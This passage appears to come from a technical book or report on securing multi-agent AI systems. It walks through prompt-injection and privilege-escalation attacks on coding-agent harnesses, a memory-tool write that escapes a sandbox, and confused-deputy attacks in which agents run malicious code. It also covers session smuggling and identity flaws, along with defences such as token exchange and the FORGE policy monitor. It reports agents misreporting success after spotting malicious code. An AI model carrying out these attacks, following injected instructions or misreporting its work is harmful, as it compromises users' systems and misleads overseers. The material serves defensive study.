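A stored goal lasts until the agent finishes or abandons it. Memory files, skills (instruction files for particular kinds of task) and configuration files last much longer. Li and colleagues describe each source from which a harness builds its context as a triple,

$$S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the content, $\rho_k$ the message role under which it loads and $\sigma_k$ its scope. The scope can be one session, one project or everything the user does on that computer. Suppose an attacker's text moves from source $S_j$ to source $S_k$ with its content more or less intact. Li and colleagues call the move *message-role context privilege escalation* if $\rho_j < \rho_k$, and *cross-scope context privilege escalation* if $\sigma_j < \sigma_k$. One move can be both.

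An instruction on a web page enters the context as tool output and is gone when the session ends. If the agent copies it into the project's memory file, it comes back in every later session on that project, under a higher role. Codex and Claude Code load project memory files as user messages, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code load them as system messages. The copied instruction would therefore have the same rank as the user in the first two harnesses and outrank the user in the other six.

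Some attacks don't need the model to copy anything, because the harness loads certain files by name. Li and colleagues set up a project in which Codex reviewed code that outsiders proposed. The maintainers had written their security rules in the project's instruction file. The attacker's proposal included a file with a special name, which Codex loads instead of the maintainers' file. The attacker used it to exclude a new package from review. Codex skipped the package, found no fault and approved code that let outsiders run commands on the server. When Li and colleagues submitted the same code without the extra file, Codex reported the flaw.

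A sandbox may not contain the problem. In another of their tests, the user ran Gemini CLI in a sandbox to study an unfamiliar project. A file deep in the project's folders led the model to save an instruction with the built-in memory tool, which could write to the user's global memory outside the sandbox. The instruction would then load in every later project, even if the user deleted the original project.

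Li and colleagues built a tool called CORA to count routes of this kind and ran it on 12 harnesses. A language model read each harness's source code and listed 463 possible context sources. Ordinary code then tested the eligible ones by planting a random string in a source and searching for it in the requests the harness sent to the model. This confirmed 282 sources, of which 183 load as system messages. Only 27 are limited to a single session.

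Li and colleagues call all 282 sources vulnerable because each is a place where text that an attacker might control reaches the context under a known role and scope, not because each was successfully attacked. CORA then listed 1,761 paths from a lower source to a higher one and tested an attack on each in two runs. In the first, the lower source contained an instruction to write something into the higher one. For the second, CORA deleted that instruction, restarted the agent with an unrelated job, and recorded whether the copied text loaded and whether the model followed it.

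With GPT-5.5, the text loaded on 1,315 paths and the model followed it on 1,034. The planted instructions were harmless, such as including a certain phrase in the answer. The follow rate is a poor guide to real attacks because a model might refuse harmful instructions more often, and a skilled attacker might word them more persuasively than CORA's template. The loading figure is more informative because it shows that agents very often write outside text into places from which the harness later loads it with more authority.

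In one case the authority came from the model's own output. Cline finds tool calls by searching the model's replies for particular tags. A user asked it to examine a bug report and to print any suspicious instructions instead of following them. The model recognised the attack and printed the text. The text contained Cline's tags, so Cline parsed the quotation as a tool call and wrote the attacker's files. Cline had no record that the passage was quoted from a stranger's bug report, and its parser treated everything in the reply as the model's own request.

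Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released new versions meant to reduce the threat. Measures under discussion include loading fewer sources and filtering out instructions meant to escalate privileges. Li and colleagues also want each vendor to publish a *context manifest*, a list of the sources its harness loads, with the role and scope of each, similar to the component lists that come with some software.

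A manifest would list the files a defender should watch, but not who wrote their current text. To track that, the harness needs to record, whenever text is saved, which agent wrote it and what that agent had been reading. An ordinary file doesn't keep this information, and the operating system attributes the change to the user's account because the agent runs under that account. Sometimes a record of who wrote the text does survive, but the harness doesn't use it. In the code review test, version control recorded that an outside contributor had added the overriding file, but Codex chose the file by its name.

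This route can bypass the message edge. If the Reader saves a note that a supplier has changed banks, the harness may load the note into the Coordinator's context the following week as a standing instruction, without any message having carried it between the two agents. The first sign of the change at the edge would be the Coordinator's payment request, where the account number would no longer match the register.

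*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations that the security company Trail of Bits published in July 2025, includes an attack of this kind. A web-browsing agent visited a malicious page and saved an instruction from it as if it were the user's preference. When the agent later visited a different page, the false preference led it to pass code to a second agent, which ran the code. Trail of Bits suggests letting agents save only predefined values. A weather assistant, for example, could remember only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius". This restriction is effective where it fits, but it rules out the free-form notes that make memory useful to a coding agent.

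### Reports from trusted agents

A coordinator sends text to its subagents when it delegates, and they send reports back. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked these reports. They distinguish two kinds of text that reach the coordinator: the data that agents produce, such as the contents of a file, and the metadata that the coordinator uses to decide what to do next, such as error messages and progress reports.

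In the simplest attack Triedman and colleagues describe, a user asks to see a file whose contents the attacker has written to look like an error message indicating that the file opens only when run as a program. The file-reading agent reports this to the coordinator, which treats it as a real obstacle and tells a code-running agent to run the file. This gives the attacker control of the computer. Triedman and colleagues call the subagents confused deputies because the attacker's request reaches the coordinator as the output of a trusted agent.

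In tests of three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, a malicious web page led the agents to run the attacker's code in 45 to 64% of runs on average, depending on the type of coordination. Standard prompt injection templates succeeded in at most 1%.

When a user openly asked for the malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and the system never ran it. When the request came through the web page, systems built on the same model ran the code in 58 to 90% of runs. Testing the models one at a time would have been badly misleading about how the group behaves. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but it reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered it to run the code.

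These rates come from models that providers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack would work now. The underlying weakness is less dated, because unless the harness records errors separately, a coordinator still has to judge from a report's wording whether something has gone wrong. In the file attack, the read had in fact succeeded. A file-reading command normally returns a status code separately from the text, and that code would have shown no error, but the file-reading agent dropped it when combining everything into one written report. Similarly, a report of success hid the coding agent's warning.

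The company's payment system has the same weakness. A supplier could send an email that resembles a bank's notice of a failed transfer, and when the Reader reports it, the Coordinator might order a second payment. Anthropic's rule that a directing model should treat its subagents' output as information is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but it relies on the model to tell a report from a disguised instruction.

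Trail of Bits rebuilt the attack with Google's Agent Development Kit and proposed metadata that would stay with each input as it passed between agents. The metadata would name the input's source, and every agent that handled the input would add an entry. Software outside the models could then block forbidden sequences, such as a web page causing code to run. The metadata would be of little use unless it covered every way input can enter the system. In another Trail of Bits demonstration, a security check scanned only web content, and the attacker got past it by hiding an instruction in the URL that the user pasted in.

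### The 2026 disclosures and the dispute over their name

In autumn 2026 the independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin disclosed attacks of this general kind. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, he demonstrated them on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, a French government digital service and the US federal government. Many of the flaws involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

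The attack starts when one agent picks up a malicious instruction from content it is processing. It passes the instruction to a second agent as an ordinary task. The second agent trusts the first because both are internal, and does something it might have refused if the attacker had asked directly. In some cases the result was *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to contact internal addresses that outsiders can't reach. Mohiuddin calls the method "protocol pivoting" because the instruction enters through one communication protocol and exploits the trust built into another.

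The flaw in Rapid7's tool had a severity score of 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September. The flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases scored 8. The tool followed web redirects to internal addresses without properly checking where they led, and Infobae reports that an attacker could trigger this by manipulating a parameter. Google fixed the flaw by checking addresses against permitted ranges and blocking unsafe ones. This check works no matter which agent made the request or why, and it uses the destination address, which the tool already had.

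Address checks don't help when the destination is permitted and only the request is illegitimate. Infobae points out that each agent in such a chain may be doing what its designers intended, so there may be no obvious sign of an attack. The outside content from which the first agent took the task would reveal the attack, but it is lost when that agent restates the instruction as its own request. The origin disappears at the same step in He and colleagues' delegation tests.

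According to the Russian report, Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting a form of prompt injection, not a new method. Vervier has a good case, since every one of these chains starts with hostile text in content that an agent processes. The same objection applies to He and colleagues, who write that their attacker doesn't rely on prompt injection, because the text reaches the subagent as a genuine user message. That is true of the subagent, but the main agent first has to follow an attacker's suggestion to delegate, and text that gets a model to do that is prompt injection on any ordinary definition.

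Even so, calling the whole chain prompt injection could lead a defender to check only where outside text enters, and the text may look innocent there. The advice that worked on Claude Code was to delegate clear steps, which is reasonable in most projects. It became dangerous only once the harness turned the delegated step into a user's order, so a detector needs to see that change as well. Verifying the sender's identity would not be enough to expose it, because the message does come from the trusted agent.

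## Establishing who sent a message

Verifying the sender's identity is enough to stop Case A, in which the Reader claims to be the Coordinator and asks the Payments agent for money. The owner first gives every agent its own credential. When an agent sends a message, trusted code attaches the identity that belongs to that credential. Code at the message edge then looks up the role the owner assigned to that identity and rejects the message if this differs from the role claimed in the message.

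### Attaching the identity

The trusted code can be the harness or the network software, but never the model, because a model can write any name that its context leads it to write. The credential must also stay out of the context. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious research assistant that got a financial assistant to disclose its chat history, system instructions and list of tools by asking a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant could have disclosed a password in the same context just as easily.

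If all the agents run inside one harness, the harness only has to record which agent produced each message. Agents that run as separate services must prove their identity over the network, usually with a signature or a token that the receiver can verify. In either case, the agents must not be able to read each other's keys. An agent that can run commands may find another agent's key file, and in Irregular's wiki test the Analyst forged an administrator's login.

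If every message has a field for the sender's role, checking the claimed role against the verified one is easy, because the code only has to compare two short strings. Role claims in the message text are harder to find, and ordinary code will miss some of them. A safer design ignores these claims and shows the receiving agent the sender's verified identity beside the message.

### What a signature proves

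A sender signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the result with the matching public key:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\mathrm{priv}}, m), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(k_{\mathrm{pub}}, m, \sigma) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

If verification returns true, a holder of the private key signed exactly the message $m$. This establishes origin, provided that only the Coordinator's harness holds the Coordinator's key. It also establishes integrity, because changing a single digit of an account number would make verification fail. The signed message should include the receiver, the time and a unique number as well as the text. Otherwise, an attacker could resend a genuine message to the same agent or a different one.

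A signature does not show why the Coordinator's model wrote the message. The harness signs it whether the model followed the accounts manager or a supplier's email. Unit 42 acknowledges the same limit for signed credentials, which rule out impersonation but do not stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent.

### Agent cards in the Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents from different makers. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website's *a2a agent cards*. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a structured file that lists its name, skills, network addresses and how callers can authenticate. A client reads the card before it has any other reason to trust the agent. *Card Signing*, a page in the documentation for the agent framework AG2, points out that someone who can alter the card can redirect calls to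 another host, drop an authentication requirement or advertise skills the agent lacks.

A signature on the card lets the client detect such changes. Before signing, the publisher puts the file into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that both sides compute over the same characters. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the verifier reads the key's name and the address of a key set from the signature, fetches the key and verifies the card. However, an impostor can sign a false card with its own key and give the address of its own key set, and the signature will be valid. The client therefore needs a list of publishers it trusts.

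Signing and verifying a card are both optional. Lin (2026) explains in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that a publisher may sign a card and that clients should verify it, but warns that a card is not an authorization decision. In AG2's software, developers must turn on signing and verification separately.

A signed card also identifies the agent receiving a call, whereas Case A depends on the caller's identity. A2A relies on ordinary web authentication to identify callers. According to cybersecurity-notes, an unsigned set of technical notes, the credentials travel in the request's headers, outside the message, and the server should check them on every request. Headers are a good place for credentials because the harness can write the headers without involving the model. But A2A leaves implementers to manage the credentials, which SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security* lists as a gap (SecureW2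 sells products to fill it).

The message's own role field does not identify the sending agent either. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (DRAFT v1.0)* limits its value to "user" or "agent", which separates the calling side from the answering side. Requests from the Reader and the Coordinator would both be labelled "user".

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

MCP mainly connects agents to tools, but a developer can also offer an agent as a tool, so some traffic between agents passes through MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the revision of 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional. That revision was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026). Its authorization rules apply to servers that clients reach over the web, while a server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment.

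If a web server uses authorization, it refuses a first request that has no token and points the client to an *authorization server*, the service that issues tokens. When the client requests a token, it must name the MCP server it wants to use. Once the user approves the access at the authorization server, the client receives the token and must attach it to every later request. The MCP server must check that the token was issued specifically for it and reject any that was not.

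The server must not forward the token either. If it calls another service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server. Without this rule, any server that received a user's token could act with the user's authority on any other service that accepted the token.

Under this rule, the further service may still need to know which user the request is for. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) notes that the specification forbids forwarding but leaves the pattern for acting on a user's behalf to each implementer. Many have taken the simplest course and use one credential for every request. In *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, peteski22 (2025) found that the official MCP servers of Grafana, GitHub and Stripe each loaded a single credential at startup. Every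 request through such a server therefore reaches the service behind it under the same identity, whichever user or agent made it.

### Passing authority on with token exchange

MCP's authorization is built on OAuth, a family of standards that includes an extension for acting on someone's behalf. That extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a request in which a program trades one token for another. The request must include a *subject token*, which represents the party on whose behalf the program is asking, and may include an *actor token*, which represents the party that will act.

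In the payment system, the Coordinator's harness would send the authorization server the accounts manager's token as the subject and its own as the actor. The server validates both and applies its policy. To decide, it can use the `may_act` field that the manager's token may contain, which lists who is allowed to act for the manager. The new token it issues has the manager in its subject field, `sub`, and the Coordinator in its actor field, `act`. Jones and colleagues call this *delegation* because the two identities stay distinct.

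The actor token is optional. If the request includes only a subject token, the exchange can only produce *impersonation*, in which the new token identifies the manager and the receiver cannot distinguish the Coordinator from the manager. Even when the request includes both tokens, the authorization server decides whether the new token names both parties.

When a task passes through several agents, `act` fields can be nested. The outermost identifies the current actor and the innermost identifies the earliest. The receiver must base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only" under the standard.

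An exchanged token can also outlast the permission it was based on. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the manager withdraws a permission at 10:00, a token issued at 9:58 may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built its own way to pass on revocations. Short lifetimes limit the damage. The standard's examples include one token that lasts a minute and another that lasts an hour.

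### Tokens that can only become narrower

An authorization server may give the new token fewer permissions than the old one, but RFC 8693 does not oblige it to. Some other token formats enforce the narrowing themselves. *Macaroons*, a format that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2014, do so with a keyed hash $H$, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. The issuer has a secret key $K$ and computes a first code from the token's identifier. Any holder can then add a condition $c_i$, such as "read only", using the latest code as the key for the next one:

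$$s_0 = H(K, \mathrm{id}), \qquad s_i = H(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The holder passes on the identifier, the conditions and only the latest code. The recipient can add a condition but can't remove one, because removal requires the earlier code $s_{i-1}$, which nobody can compute from $s_i$. The service that holds $K$ recomputes the whole series of codes and enforces every condition.

In the sequence from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a coordinator forwarded a request to a finance agent and dropped the restriction that the job was read-only. A narrowed token would have carried that restriction along, but it would have made no difference if the finance agent's tool accepted that agent's own standing credential. The tool has to require the token that came with the request.

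The table shows how much of all this a system can leave out and still follow the standards.

| Mechanism | Mandatory | Optional, recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 agent cards | Basic fields such as the agent's name, version and skills | Declaring authentication methods and signing the card are optional; verifying a signature is recommended |
| MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 | If a web server uses authorization: a token in every request, a check that it was issued for this server, no forwarding | Authorization as a whole is optional; short-lived tokens are recommended; the way to act for a user at a further service is left open |
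| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | A subject token; ignoring earlier actors in access decisions | The actor token, the target service and the requested permissions are optional; naming the actor in the new token is up to the authorization server |

### Case A with a token

Suppose the company uses token exchange and requires a sender-role field in every message. The Reader sends the Payments agent a request to pay an invoice, with "Coordinator" in that field. The Reader's harness attaches a token with these contents:

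```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "sub": "accounts-manager@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "reader@agents.company.example" },
  "scope": "messages:send",
  "nbf": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367260
}
```

The check first verifies the authorization server's signature on the token and confirms that the token is meant for the Payments agent (`aud`) and that the time falls within its one-minute life (`nbf` to `exp`). The token is genuine, so it passes. The check then looks up the current actor, the Reader, in the owner's list of agents (part of what Kachuee and colleagues call the Control Plane). The Reader's assigned role is to read invoices, but the message claims the role of Coordinator, so the check refuses the message and logs both roles. Pillar Security's *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation*, an entry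 in a catalogue of AI risks, also recommends rejecting mismatched identity claims.

Checking only the `sub` field would have let the request through, since the Reader does work for the accounts manager. Checking an impersonation token would also have let it through, because such a token has no `act` field to contradict the Reader's claim. Solving Case A therefore depends on an optional part of the standard.

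### Case B passes

In Case B, a supplier's email leads the Coordinator to request a payment that nobody approved. The token for this request lists the accounts manager as its subject and the Coordinator as its current actor. Both entries are true, because the manager started the job and the Coordinator sent the message. The Coordinator also holds the role it claims. The check can verify only these facts, not whether anyone approved the payment, so it correctly lets the message through.

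A longer chain of actors would not help, because the chain lists the parties that held credentials. The supplier never held any and only wrote text that a credentialed agent read.

Unit 42 demonstrated a similar situation over A2A in 2025. A user asked a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant passed the request to a malicious remote research assistant. Before returning the news, the research assistant used the open session to send further instructions, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. Unit 42 calls this *agent session smuggling*. An identity check would have found nothing wrong, because the instructions came from the agent that the financial assistant had contacted.

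The financial assistant's activity log showed the attack. The news request was in row 7 and the answer in row 12, and the four rows between them recorded actions the request did not call for, including the purchase. A user of a normal chat window would probably have seen only the news summary. This was a laboratory demonstration, and Unit 42 had not observed the technique in real attacks or found a flaw in A2A itself. It considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents, as the company does in the payment system.

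### Identity taken from the message

The identity check fails if the software takes the sender's identity from something the sender wrote. ServiceNow, whose cloud software many large companies use for jobs such as IT support, made this mistake in 2025. Its chatbot accepted messages from outside programs, and ServiceNow had added channels that let outside AI agents reach its own. AppOmni, a security company, found two faults in how those channels identified callers.

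The channels authenticated the calling program with a single fixed secret that ServiceNow had shipped to every customer. They identified the user by an email address in the request and linked the sender to the matching account, without requiring a password or a second factor. Anyone who had the secret could therefore give orders as an administrator by supplying the administrator's email address.

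Aaron Costello of AppOmni used this to make one of ServiceNow's agents create a new account and give it administrator rights. The agent had to ask for confirmation before each step, but the attacker could send the confirmation too, and the software treated it as the administrator's. ServiceNow's separate A2A interface required callers to log in, but the attack reached the same agents through the chatbot's interface, which did not.

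AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secrets and removing the agent that Costello had used. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gave the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reported no known exploitation.

This kind of attack is hard to find in a log because each entry looks like a normal action by the administrator. An investigator could compare the entries with the sign-in records and find that the administrator had no session at the time. A more direct remedy is to log how the software established each identity, for example "signed token" or "address in request". A search for "address in request" would then find every affected action.

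### Shared accounts, replays and broken chains

Many organisations give an agent a *service account*, a login for a program instead of a person. If the company's three agents shared one, messages from the Reader and the Coordinator would arrive under the same identity, and the check could not detect Case A. Every row of the log would show the same name, so the best clue would be one account doing work assigned to several roles, such as reading a supplier's email and moving money a few seconds later.

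The requester's identity can be lost in the same way when many people use one agent. In an article for The Hacker News, the security vendor Wing Security describes a new employee with limited access who asks a shared marketing agent about lost customers. The agent has broad access to the data and returns details that the employee could not have opened directly. The log attributes the query to the agent, which was allowed to make it. The example is hypothetical and the vendor has a product to sell, but the problem follows directly from how service accounts work.

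In a *replay*, somebody records a genuine message and sends it again. The signature is still valid because the message hasn't changed. If each message has a unique number, the receiver can refuse the second copy, and the log will show the same number twice. A repeated number doesn't prove an attack, because software often resends a message when it gets no answer. Without the numbers, two similar payment requests in the log could both be legitimate. A stolen token is harder to spot because the thief can attach it to new messages. According to the Model Context Protocol, these requests look legitimate to the server that receives them. The signs of theft are indirect, such as a token being used from an unfamiliar machine.

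A delegation chain can also lose its earlier links. Suppose the manager's request passes through the Coordinator and a second agent before it reaches the Payments agent. If the second exchange leaves out the earlier actor, the Payments agent's log entry will list the manager and the second agent but not the Coordinator. If an exchange produces an impersonation token, the entry will list only the manager. Neither entry looks incomplete by itself, so detecting the omission requires comparing the entry with the authorization server's record of which programs requested which tokens.

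RFC 8693 has no rules for preserving a chain across several exchanges. Engineers are working on this at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six sets of rules, which differ in how much of the chain a receiver may see. A related draft, *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (IETF, 2026), lists MCP and A2A systems among its intended uses and would let receivers rely on nested actors in some circumstances instead of treating them only as information. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to describe the actor, including what type of entity it is. All three are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire unless someone renews them.

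*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, by a contributor to the IETF's OAuth mailing list, raises the further objection that the nested entries have no signatures of their own, so an attacker with two genuine tokens could combine parts of them into a chain that never happened. This attack is difficult where a single trusted server signs every token, because the attacker would have to get that server to sign the false chain. The objection is stronger when a task crosses several organisations and each one's server copies the history it receives from the last. The company's payment system has only one authorization server, so its simplest protection is to keep that server's record of every exchange and reconstruct the chain from it.

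## Checking messages and actions against a policy

In Case B, the Payments agent receives a request with a valid token that truthfully names the accounts manager and the Coordinator. To stop the payment, the company needs a policy check, which is ordinary code that compares recorded facts with written rules and returns allow or deny. A *reference monitor* is a component that runs this check on every attempt to use a protected resource. It runs outside the agents, so an agent that believes an attacker's story still can't pay unless the rules allow the payment.

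The company can check messages between agents and actions sent to the payment tool, and hold back any that violate the policy. The simplest rules need only the sender and receiver, while the most expressive need a history of what influenced the request.

### Routes, formats and capability lists

A *route rule* lists which agents may send messages to which others. Three agents have six possible sender-receiver pairs, but the company needs only four, because the Coordinator exchanges messages with each of the other two. The Reader has no reason to write to the Payments agent, so a route rule blocks Case A without checking the role the sender claims, if the sender's identity is reliable.

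In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) used a route rule in a deployment of the personal assistant OpenClaw. They split one person's assistant into four agents: one each for private matters, the person's manager, a project team and an outside client. The rule allowed queries in four of the 12 possible directions between agents. The client agent could not query the private agent, but it could query the project agent, which could query the private one. Information could therefore still reach the client in two steps, and they added rules about what each reply may contain.

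A *format rule* fixes the fields of each kind of message. A payment request might need an invoice number, a supplier, an amount and an account, with no free text where an instruction could be hidden. Rejecting incomplete messages also matters, because a rule that checks the account may pass by default if the account is missing. Palumbo and colleagues prevented this in one of their policies with a separate rule that denies a risky action if its destination field is empty.

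A *capability list* records which actions each agent may take. For example, the Reader's list leaves out the payment tool. A fixed list gives an agent the same rights for every job, whereas *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties them to the current job. Trusted code turns the user's authorization into a grant that limits the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and the depth of further delegation. An agent that delegates can narrow these limits but not widen them. In one example, a contract includes an instruction to send confidential terms to an outside address before formatting the document. A formatting subagent could not follow this instruction if its grant covered no outside destinations.

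None of these rules catches Case B, because the Coordinator is allowed to write to the Payments agent, the request has the right fields, and the payment tool is on the Payments agent's list.

### The rights of everyone in the chain

Siu and colleagues illustrate the confused deputy with an employee who asks an agent for all staff salaries. The employee may not open the HR database, but the agent may, and Siu and colleagues argue that it should act with the employee's permissions instead of its own. In a longer chain, the check can require everyone to hold the right. If $\mathrm{Priv}(p_i)$ is the set of actions open to principal $p_i$, the check allows action $a$ only if

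$$a \in \mathrm{Priv}(p_0) \cap \mathrm{Priv}(p_1) \cap \dots \cap \mathrm{Priv}(p_n).$$

The intersection rules out confused deputies, as *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines them, because one missing right anywhere in the chain excludes the action. *Pyronia* (2019), an access-control system for software on connected devices, applies the same idea inside a single program. When the program tries to use a protected resource, Pyronia traces the chain of function calls that led there and requires every function in that chain that the developer's policy lists to have the permission.

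*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) proves a related result for authority that can only shrink. If $C_i$ is the authority that reaches step $i$, and $C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i$ at every step, the last agent receives no right that the original request lacked. The proof also assumes that agents hold no authority of their own outside such chains. Agents with standing credentials and MCP servers with a single shared credential both violate that assumption.

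The intersection also blocks services meant to act for less privileged callers. The company deliberately gave the Coordinator no right to move money, so a strict intersection would refuse every payment the Coordinator requests. *A Simple Semantics and Static Analysis for Stack Inspection* (2013) gives the example of a password service. Users may change their passwords but may not write to the file that stores them, so the service writes to it for them. It first checks that the caller may change a password, then declares that it is using its own right to write to the file. *Generating Stack-based Access Control Policies* (2013) describes how Java allows this. The check works back through the callers and stops at a method marked as privileged, so callers further back don't need the permission. A user's program can't get around the check by marking its own method as privileged, because the program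 has no right to the file.

The Payments agent needs such an exception. It may use its own right to move money on the Coordinator's behalf, but only after checking that the Coordinator may submit payment requests and that the register holds a matching approval. If it checked only that the caller was the Coordinator, it would be a confused deputy again.

Adding up the rights in the chain doesn't account for the supplier in Case B, who isn't in the chain. *Delegation Without Trust* requires that each step's authority be traceable to a human grant, but in Case B the trace leads only to the accounts manager. To account for the supplier, the check needs information about what influenced the request.

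### FORGE's event graph

Palumbo and colleagues built a reference monitor called FORGE that records influence in an *event graph*. Every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge leads from each event to any later event that may have depended on it. Edges therefore link an agent's earlier events to its later ones, a message to whatever its receiver does after reading it, and a tool call to its result. If no path connects two events, FORGE treats them as independent, even if one happened first. When several agents work at once, inferring influence from time order alone would greatly overstate it.

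FORGE can't observe which parts of the context a model used, so it assumes the model used all of them. It draws an edge from every message in the model's input to each reply. Extra edges can make FORGE block something harmless, but a missing edge would leave an influence out of the policy check.

In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document. An instruction hidden in the document leads the agent to read an internal file and email its contents to an outsider. An email to an outsider may be perfectly proper, but this one depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. The owner can forbid that combination in Datalog, a rule language first developed for databases:

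```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).

HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).

Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line marks untrusted input as *tainted*, and the second passes the mark to every event that depends on a tainted one. Because that rule refers to itself, taint can spread through any number of steps, including from one agent to another. The next two lines track secrets in the same way, and the last blocks an outgoing message that carries both marks.

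FORGE decides on each action as follows:

1. It suspends the action and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the policy engine's copy of the event graph includes everything that message depends on.
3. It gathers the facts, which are the action and its arguments, the principal's identity and roles from a verified credential, and the relevant part of the graph.
4. The policy engine derives everything that follows from the facts and the rules.
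5. If `Deny(a)` follows, FORGE blocks the action and tells the agent why. If `Allow(a)` follows and `Deny(a)` does not, the action goes ahead. If neither follows, the owner's default applies.

This order of precedence is called *deny-overrides*. A careless `Allow` rule cannot cancel an existing prohibition. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies will never run, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE (complete mediation) and the facts are accurate.

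### What FORGE prevented and what it cost

One test of FORGE used MALADE, a multi-agent system that assesses whether drugs cause particular health outcomes. The policy allowed the agent that queries a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database to do so only if it had obtained approval in that session and was working for a user with the right role. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, no unauthorised queries reached the database. The system answered correctly in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE. FORGE increased the mean run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the mean cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, mostly because blocked agents had to register and try again.

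This test had no attacker, and the denial message even told agents to keep calling the registration tool until it approved them. FORGE reliably made the agents take a required step, but the result doesn't show how FORGE would handle an attacker who can obtain approvals.

Palumbo and colleagues tested attacks using AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which tool results contain injected instructions. The table gives results for a GPT-4o agent whose harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

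| Additional defence | Benign tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE, context-wide taint policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

The context-wide policy comes from FIDES, an earlier defence, and forbids consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for this type of action and where the action's destination or target came from.

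With the provenance policy, attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of benign tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. The 0.9% includes some attempts that FORGE blocked but AgentDojo counted as successes. Excluding those, 10 of 4,745 attacks succeeded. In all ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE did not check.

The tool filter, in which a language model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request, achieved most of the reduction and kept more of the agent's usefulness. FORGE's further gain is probably worth the extra loss of usefulness for an agent that moves money, but much less so for one that looks up restaurants. All the attacks used one standard template, so they don't show how well FORGE would work against an attacker who had studied its rules.

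Enforcement can also help agents complete their tasks. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. With FORGE, the models' average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini's airline score fell slightly. The rules in these tests followed the business's policy, so a blocked action was often a mistake that the agent could correct. The median enforcement decision took less than a millisecond.

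### Rules for Cases B and C

A taint rule doesn't work for the company's payments, because even a legitimate payment depends on a supplier's email. The company needs to require an approval instead, wherever the request comes from. In the rules below, `Pays` holds the invoice, supplier, amount and account from a call to the payment tool. The approvals come from the register, which only the accounts manager can change.

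For Case B, the check denies any payment without a matching approval:

```
Covers(p, a)   :- InvoiceApproval(p, inv, amt),
                  Pays(a, inv, _, amt, _).
Covers(p, a)   :- StandingApproval(p, sup, limit),
                  Pays(a, _, sup, amt, _), amt <= limit.
```

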